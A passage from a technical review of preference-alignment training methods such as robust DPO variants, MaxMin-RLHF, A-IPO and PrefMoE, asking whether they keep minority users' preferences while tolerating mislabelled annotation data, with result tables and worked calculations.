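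One test in *MaxMin-RLHF* used two preferences, one for positive text and one for concise text, and the trained model wrote text that was both. This is a good result for a max-min method, but the two preferences are compatible, so the result doesn't show what would happen to users who want opposite things.

### Tri-level robust DPO

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine group weighting with two other safeguards. Their training objective prepares the model for three kinds of change between training and use: a different mix of groups, differently worded prompts and different preferences. For the prompts, it adds small worst-case disturbances to the numbers that represent each prompt inside the model. For the preferences, it adds a penalty on positive margins. (When the margin is positive, the resulting loss is identical to cDPO's, and when it is negative, the loss is plain DPO's.)

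The tests include versions with only one safeguard, which makes it possible to see what group weighting contributes. Jian and Yang describe group-robust preference optimisation as a special case of their group-only version. These are results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged here over the paper's five test conditions:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 83.5% | 77.1% |
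| Group weighting only | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Margin penalty only | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Prompt disturbance only | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| All three | 85.5% | 82.3% |

Group weighting alone raised worst-group accuracy by less than half a point, and by about a quarter of a point on LLaMA-3.2-1B. Almost all of the full method's five-point gain over DPO on Qwen could come from the prompt disturbances, which apply equally to every group.

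The likely explanation is that the groups were clusters of text rather than people. Jian and Yang grouped texts from a dataset about emotions into six clusters of similar prompts and responses, and reward functions supplied the preferences. A model can be less accurate on one cluster because the prompts in it are harder, even if the clusters don't conflict. Making the model less sensitive to wording would then help on that cluster without having to lower accuracy on another. The results are encouraging for reducing uneven performance across topics, but they don't measure whether the model retains the preferences of a minority of users.

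### Inferring what a user wants

A model that knew each user's preference would avoid the trade-off in the 80:20 example. *A-IPO* (Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer that preference from the prompt. The system splits the prompt into sub-questions, looks up related facts on Wikipedia and passes the result to a classifier that predicts the user's intent. The language model receives this intent as an extra input, and responses get a bonus for being similar to it.

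The main benchmark, Real-pref, covers food, health, religion, language, music and regional customs, with 231 categories of intent. GPT-4 wrote both responses to each prompt, one respecting the cultural clues in the prompt and one ignoring them. GPT-4 also judged the trained models' answers against the benchmark's own:

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.6% | 31.9% |
| Group distributional preference optimisation | 61.8% | 38.9% |
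| A-IPO | 68.1% | 41.6% |
| A-IPO without inferred intents | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Replacing the inferred intents with one fixed average intent eliminated the method's entire advantage over DPO on GPT-2 Large, so the model evidently uses the information in the inferred intents.

Wang and colleagues devote a section to majority and minority preferences, but they support it with the same averages over the whole benchmark, which don't show whether minority users benefit. An average gain of 9.5 points could come from a gain of about 12 points on 80% of the prompts and none on the remaining 20%. A separate score for the less common intents would have shown whether minority users gained too.

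The paper's third benchmark, which extends the American part of GlobalOpinionQA, is even less suitable for measuring whether a method retains minority preferences, because it labels each question's most popular answer as the preferred response. A-IPO's win rate of 53.2% there, against DPO's 48.8% on the same model, shows that it is better at matching the majority.

Wang and colleagues also report that the similarity bonus increases the reward margin, but adding any positive number to the margin would do that. The bonus depends on the recorded responses and the intent, so the larger margin doesn't show that the language model has learned to separate the responses better.

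### A score for collapse towards popular answers

Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer (2026), in *PrefMoE*, study models that answer questions about images for particular users. They call it group preference collapse when such a model attributes popular tastes to a user who doesn't share them. To measure it, they ask yes-or-no questions about items outside the user's acceptable preferences:

$$\text{Collapse} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O} \hat{y}_i\,\mathbb{1}\big[\text{pop}(p_i) > \text{pop}(p_i^*)\big].$$

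Here $O$ is the set of questions, and $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 if the model wrongly predicts that the user would like item $p_i$. The error counts toward the collapse score only if $p_i$ is more popular among all users than $p_i^*$, an item the user does like. For example, if a user likes climbing, which is less popular than yoga but more popular than fencing, wrongly predicting that they would like yoga adds to the score, but making the same error about fencing does not.

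PrefMoE stores each user's preferences as a set of numbers for each area of life, such as travel or fashion. It splits each set into a part shared by all users and a personal remainder, gives rare preferences extra weight in training, and uses small add-on modules to apply the relevant preferences to each question. PrefMoE trains its model on questions with known answers rather than preference pairs, so it isn't a DPO variant.

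The main test covers 50 people. These are the results without any earlier conversation:

| Base model | Training | Accuracy on preference questions | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 33.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Full fine-tuning | 44.1% | 34.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | PrefMoE | 67.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 46.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Full fine-tuning | 59.5% | 40.2% |
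| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | PrefMoE | 78.9% | 11.0% |

The untrained and fine-tuned models often collapsed even though they received written descriptions of the user's preferences.

When Lyu and colleagues added a component meant to protect rare preferences, accuracy on preference questions rose from 57.0% to 61.3%, but collapse barely fell, from 33.3% to 32.9%. Training with invented users, who combined the tastes of several real ones, reduced collapse to 22.8%. Forcing the model to represent different areas of life separately reduced it to 14.6%.

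The collapse score also mixes up a bias towards popular items with a general tendency to say yes. If 80 of 100 questions are about items more popular than the user's own preference, a model that says yes to half the questions at random scores 40%, although it has no bias towards popular items. A model that always says no scores zero, the best possible result. Reporting how often the model wrongly accepts less popular items would separate the two kinds of error. PrefMoE's higher accuracy makes it unlikely that the model just learned to say no, but the collapse score alone couldn't rule that out.

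### What each method keeps and needs to know

| Method | What it tries to keep | Information needed for training | Information needed about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | One acceptable answer for the worst-off group | A record of which votes came from the same person; the method infers the groups | None |
| Group-robust preference optimisation | A similar quality of fit for every group | The group behind each vote | The user's group |
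| Group distributional preference optimisation | The population's spread of answers | The belief behind each response, and the share of people who hold it | None |
| Tri-level robust DPO | Accuracy on the worst group when conditions change | A group or cluster for each pair | None in the published test |
| A-IPO | An answer fitted to the inferred intent | Labelled intents | Clues in the prompt |
| PrefMoE | An answer fitted to a known user | Each user's profile and preferences | The user's identity |

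These goals can conflict. In the 80:20 example, a model that reproduces the population's spread gives 32% of users an answer they didn't want, compared with 20% for a model that always follows the majority. Under the first model, minority users get the wrong answer four times in five. That may be fine for simulating a survey, one of the uses Yao and colleagues have in mind. It may also be fine when a user asks for several answers, since a minority user would have a 67% chance of seeing the long answer at least once in five independent attempts. When a user wants a single piece of advice, reproducing the spread is a poor substitute for knowing that user's preference.

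When the model can't tell users apart, improving results for the minority often worsens them for the majority. The majority's accuracy falls from 100% to 80% with proportional answers and to 50% with the coin flip. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case objective can lower average performance. They offer a setting that balances worst-case and average performance but leave open how to choose it. They expect the objective to help little when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. Fitting answers to users avoids the trade-off between majority and minority in principle, because one person's answer doesn't have to suit everyone else.

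### Small groups and unknown membership

Small groups make both training and measurement less reliable. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 pairs and the two groups have equal weight, each minority pair counts 99 times as much as a majority pair, so one mislabelled minority pair does as much damage as 99 mislabelled majority pairs. In Jian and Yang's theoretical bound, the error in the model's parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the error takes 16 times as many pairs from that group.

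Like any minimum, worst-group accuracy is also sensitive to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of six groups, and each group has 50 test pairs, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 73% on average. Researchers should therefore report each group's score with its margin of error.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a group. Under a worst-case objective, a group's influence doesn't depend on its size, so dividing one population into two groups can give it more protection than leaving it whole. People who differ from their own group's majority get no protection if the data include only that majority's choice.

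Often nobody knows which group a voter or user belongs to. Developers can cluster the data, but clusters of similar texts, like those in the tri-level test, will tend to reflect topics instead of kinds of people. Developers can also infer types of voter from patterns in their choices, as *MaxMin-RLHF* does. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method, EM-DPO, that does the same for DPO, and note that it takes a lot of computation and depends on how developers define the subgroups.

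Guessing a user's group when they ask a question carries other risks. Suppose a model guesses correctly for 90% of users in both groups and always follows its guess. Its worst-group accuracy is 90%, far better than any model without information about the user can achieve. But of every 100 users, it places 26 in the minority, 8 of whom belong to the majority. If its guesses are right only 70% of the time, its pooled accuracy falls below the 80% of a model that always follows the majority's preferences, even though accuracy for the minority rises from zero to 70%.

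Wrong guesses can also be offensive. In one of A-IPO's examples, the question is which drink most likely caused a man's fatty liver disease, and the system's candidate clues from his name include "Muslim" and "Middle-East". The instructions for a later step forbid the system to assert someone's religion from a name alone, and Wang and colleagues warn that inaccurate inferences could reinforce stereotypes. A user who holds a minority view within the inferred group would be especially badly served, because the model would replace the general population's preferences with group preferences the user doesn't share. Asking users directly what they want would avoid the guess but add an extra question.

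## Can a method resist wrong labels without erasing dissent?

No method can reliably resist wrong labels and preserve dissent using only anonymous votes, because nobody can tell from such votes why people disagree. Suppose a dataset holds one anonymous vote per pair, and 80% of the votes on pairs like the necklace question favour the short answer. The other 20% could all be mistakes, or they could come from a fifth of people who want the long answer. A loss that uses only those votes trains the same model in both cases, even though each calls for a different one.

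### One vote share, two right answers

When annotators split 80:20 on a pair of responses, rDPO can erase the minority preference. With an assumed flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the top of the range that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives for most real annotation noise, its effective target (the vote share after correction for expected errors) is $(0.8-0.2)/0.6 = 1$. Its loss therefore equals DPO's loss on a unanimous vote. Plain DPO settles at a margin of $\text{logit}(0.8) = 1.39$, which preserves the 80:20 split.

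rDPO's result is right if the contrary votes were errors and wrong if they were dissent. The table extends the calculation to two other losses and to a population with both errors and dissent. It gives the share of people who, according to an unconstrained model, prefer the short answer, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ for cDPO and rDPO and $\alpha = 14$ for ROPO:

| What lies behind the votes | True share | Recorded share | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO's loss |
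|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% errors, no dissent | 100% | 80% | 80% | 68% | 100% | 98% |
| 20% dissent, no errors | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% | 100% | 98% |
| 20% dissent and 20% errors | 80% | 68% | 68% | 61% | 80% | 94% |

The first two rows have identical results because the recorded votes are identical. In the third row, rDPO removes the errors and keeps the dissent because the assumed flip rate matches the real error rate. So rDPO can correct errors without erasing dissent if developers know the error rate, but they can't find it by tuning $\varepsilon$ on held-out anonymous votes. A prediction of 80% fits an 80:20 split best whatever caused the split, so log loss would be lowest at $\varepsilon = 0$ in both of the first two rows.

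At $\beta = 0.1$, though, even DPO's margin of 1.39 multiplies the odds of the short answer by about a million, so the DPO and rDPO models may produce very similar answers.

Saravanan and colleagues calculated exactly what anonymous votes leave uncertain. With an 80:20 split, anywhere from 0% to 40% of responses could hide a tie or an abstention, and lasting disagreement could range from none to a complete split between people who never change their minds. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about the annotators, no method that learns by minimising an average loss can reliably estimate how much preferences vary between people. Most practical methods learn this way.

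An extra assumption can narrow the range. If every vote has the same chance of being an error, the pairs with the fewest contrary votes set an upper limit on that chance. Suppose some easy pairs split 95:5. The error rate is then at most 5%, so at least 17% of people must prefer the long necklace answer. But people probably make more mistakes on difficult pairs, in which case the 5% limit would be too low for them.

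### Asking the same person more than once

Records of who cast each vote make the two explanations testable. Under independent errors at a rate of 20%, an annotator departs from the majority on two given pairs $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of the time. If a stable minority of 20% differs on both pairs, the figure is 20%. The test described earlier, showing people the same pair twice, also separates the two explanations:

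| What lies behind the 80:20 votes | One person departs from the majority on both of two pairs | One person changes their answer to a repeated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 20% of votes | 4% | 32% |
| A stable minority of 20% that differs on both pairs | 20% | 0% |
| Two unrelated minorities of 20%, one on each pair | 4% | 0% |
| 40% of annotators click at random, and the rest make no mistakes | 10% | 20% |
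| 20% of annotators misread the instructions in the same way every time | 20% | 0% |

Fifty annotators are enough to tell the first two rows apart using two different pairs. If developers infer a stable minority whenever six or more people disagree with the majority on both pairs, they will be wrong less than 5% of the time in either case. Repeating a single pair takes fewer people, because if errors are independent, the chance that ten annotators will all repeat their own first answers is about 2%.

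The third row shows why votes on different pairs aren't always enough to distinguish dissent from error. People who dissent about necklaces may have ordinary tastes in summaries, so their dissent looks like random error unless someone asks them about necklaces again.

Real votes will usually contain both errors and dissent. Repeated votes from the same annotators can measure the mixture by providing the error rate $\varepsilon$ that rDPO needs, which anonymous votes can't provide. Suppose annotators change their answers 18% of the time, and only because of independent errors. The error rate is then 10%, because $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, rDPO would turn the recorded 80% into 87.5% and leave 12.5% of people preferring the long answer.

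Saravanan and colleagues suggest asking people the same question twice on a smaller subset of the data and using ordinary votes for the rest. Their general bound requires about 340 people asked twice and 1,370 single votes on a question to distinguish a complete 80:20 split from no lasting disagreement with 95% confidence. The bound is cautious because it covers every possible mixture, but the three to five votes per pair in current datasets are probably still far too few to classify individual pairs.

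### Consistent answers can still be mistakes

The last row of the table is the hardest case, because neither test separates a consistent misreading from a consistent preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of annotators choosing the more "helpful" response. One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, so each may be consistently answering a different question. Personalising the model would be the wrong remedy if clearer instructions would remove the disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether a question works the same way across groups, or asking annotators how they interpreted it.

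Inconsistent answers are ambiguous too. Someone may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, or may form a weak preference on the spot that depends on the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that answers given without an opinion deserve little or no weight, while weak preferences can still carry useful information. Treating all inconsistency as error would discard both kinds of answer.

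Discarding inconsistent annotators can also change the majority verdict. In two datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings were skewed in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of annotators would reverse some close votes, but such a large shift means developers can't assume this cleaning is neutral.

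Even with a perfect test for lasting disagreement, developers would still have to make a value judgment about which disagreements to preserve. Saravanan and colleagues say they don't consider every lasting disagreement worth preserving. For example, a minority might consistently prefer abusive answers, and developers could have good reasons not to serve that preference.

### Adaptive-DPO suppresses errors and minority tastes together

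Some developers want to reduce the influence of both wrong labels and dissenting ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, developed Adaptive-DPO for text-to-image models. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied MultiPref.) They use "minority" for any label that conflicts with the consensus, whether the annotator made a mistake or has a "valid but niche" preference. They argue that both kinds interfere with learning widely shared criteria, such as image quality and a good match to the prompt.

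One of their examples is a prompt for a fantasy illustration of a girl who used to be a cat. The Pick-a-Pic dataset records the right-hand image as the winner, but when the researchers asked 25 people, 18 preferred the left-hand one. The recorded label is a minority view, but seven people shared it, so it is unlikely to be a labelling mistake.

Adaptive-DPO looks for such labels by comparing several versions of the model, namely the current one and running averages of its past weights. For version $k$, let $d_k$ be the log-ratio difference, which is positive when the version agrees with the label. The score is

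$$u = s\,c, \qquad c = 1 - \frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sigma(\rho\,d_k), \qquad s = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big(d_k-\bar d\,\big)^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of versions, $\bar d$ is their average and $\rho$ is a scaling factor, set to 15. The first part, $c$, is high when the versions contradict the label, and $s$ is high when they disagree with one another. The pair's weight in the loss is $1/(1+k_1u)$, where $k_1$ sets the strength of the reduction. A further term asks for a larger margin on pairs with a low score.

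Zhang and colleagues call the two parts "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but both describe the model and use no information about annotators. They therefore can't show whether an unusual label is a mistake or reflects the annotator's preference.

Multiplying the two parts also means that a pair can keep its full weight even when the model steadily contradicts its label. Suppose two versions have differences of −0.1 and −0.7. With $k_1 = 10$, the setting for the smaller of the two image models, the pair's weight falls to 0.38. If both versions have a difference of −0.4, the average contradiction is the same, but $s$ is zero and the weight doesn't fall. The score still works to some extent in practice, since flipped pairs made up a larger share of the pairs with high scores when the team flipped 20% of the labels.

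The main noise test used Stable Diffusion 1.5. These are average scores from ImageReward, a model that predicts people's image preferences (higher is better, and the untrained model scored −0.15):

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for image models | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| rDPO | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Adaptive-DPO | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

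Adaptive-DPO scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than DPO did with none, and its score fell less than DPO's when labels were flipped. Part of its lead may come from weak baselines, since fine-tuning on the chosen images scored 0.31 without added flips. On SDXL, a larger image model, Adaptive-DPO only narrowly beat rDPO, scoring 0.95 against 0.93, while DPO scored 0.87.

The flipped labels are errors by construction, so this is good evidence that Adaptive-DPO resists random errors, but it doesn't show how the method treats niche tastes. The gains on the original labels don't show this either, because all four evaluation scores come from models of general image quality or preference. Removing mistakes could raise such scores, but so could removing the tastes of the seven people in the example. Zhang and colleagues aimed to match general taste and largely succeeded, but they didn't measure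 the effect on people who don't share it.

The Adaptive-DPO paper suggests that the risk of erasing dissent is smaller for text, on the grounds that the criteria are simpler and the noisy labels are mainly errors. However, the MultiPref analysis attributed most of the disagreement to taste, so using Adaptive-DPO on chatbot data could suppress a lot of real disagreement.

### Does PLC-DPO's tie weight detect dissent?

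Cho and colleagues present the slight rise in PLC-DPO's tie weight on MultiPref, mentioned earlier, as evidence that it captures human disagreement. These are the full results, without further training:

| Annotators' votes | Pairs | Average tie weight | Change from unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 | – |
| Divergent | 4,774 | 0.090 | +11.5% |
| Mostly ties | 1,274 | 0.100 | +22.9% |

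(The paper's appendix gives the change for divergent pairs as −1.6%, which contradicts its own averages. The percentages above come from those averages.)

Both increases are statistically significant ($p < 10^{-15}$), but with thousands of pairs in each group, even a very small difference can be. Cho and colleagues don't report how well the tie weight separates individual MultiPref pairs. In their test on pairs with equal quality scores, a similar increase came with an AUROC of 0.619. If the MultiPref weights vary about as much, a randomly chosen divergent pair would have a higher tie weight than a randomly chosen unanimous one only about 60% of the time.

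The tie weight may simply rise slightly when two responses are close, which would also explain the order of the groups. The weight is highest where most annotators called a tie, which is almost the opposite of firm dissent. The divergent group mixes near ties, single mistakes and real conflicts, so its average can't show which of them raised the weight.

The flip weight matters more for dissent, but Cho and colleagues don't report it for MultiPref. If the flip weight rises more than the tie weight when people disagree, as it did on pairs with equal scores, PLC-DPO will reverse some dissenting votes instead of treating the pair as undecided. The MultiPref result is therefore only weak evidence that PLC-DPO detects contested pairs, and it doesn't show that the method protects dissent.

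### Tests of both outcomes on the same models

A search found no studies that test the same preference-trained models for both stability under flipped labels and retention of minority preferences. Jian and Yang's test of tri-level DPO comes fairly close, but its groups were clusters of texts rather than people.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) measures worst-group accuracy in image classification when wrong labels occur only in small subgroups, such as waterbirds photographed on land. At a noise rate of 60% in those subgroups, its method had a worst-group accuracy of 78.3% on bird photographs and 84.8% on photographs of faces. Methods that correct a label using similar examples can become unreliable in this test because many of those examples are also mislabeled. Preference methods that judge a label by what the model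 learned from similar pairs could have the same weakness. The test doesn't cover dissent, though, because every image has a correct answer.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B on film preferences with a reinforcement-learning method that uses clusters of users, then replaces some of the cluster labels with random ones. With correct labels, accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 71.9% for the ordinary version of the method, and the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters was 11.3 points instead of 12.5. Both advantages shrank as more cluster labels became random, and the gain in accuracy disappeared when all of them were. This shows what happens when developers assign users to the wrong groups. It doesn't show whether a method can correct wrong preference labels without erasing minority preferences, because the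 users' recorded preferences stayed the same.
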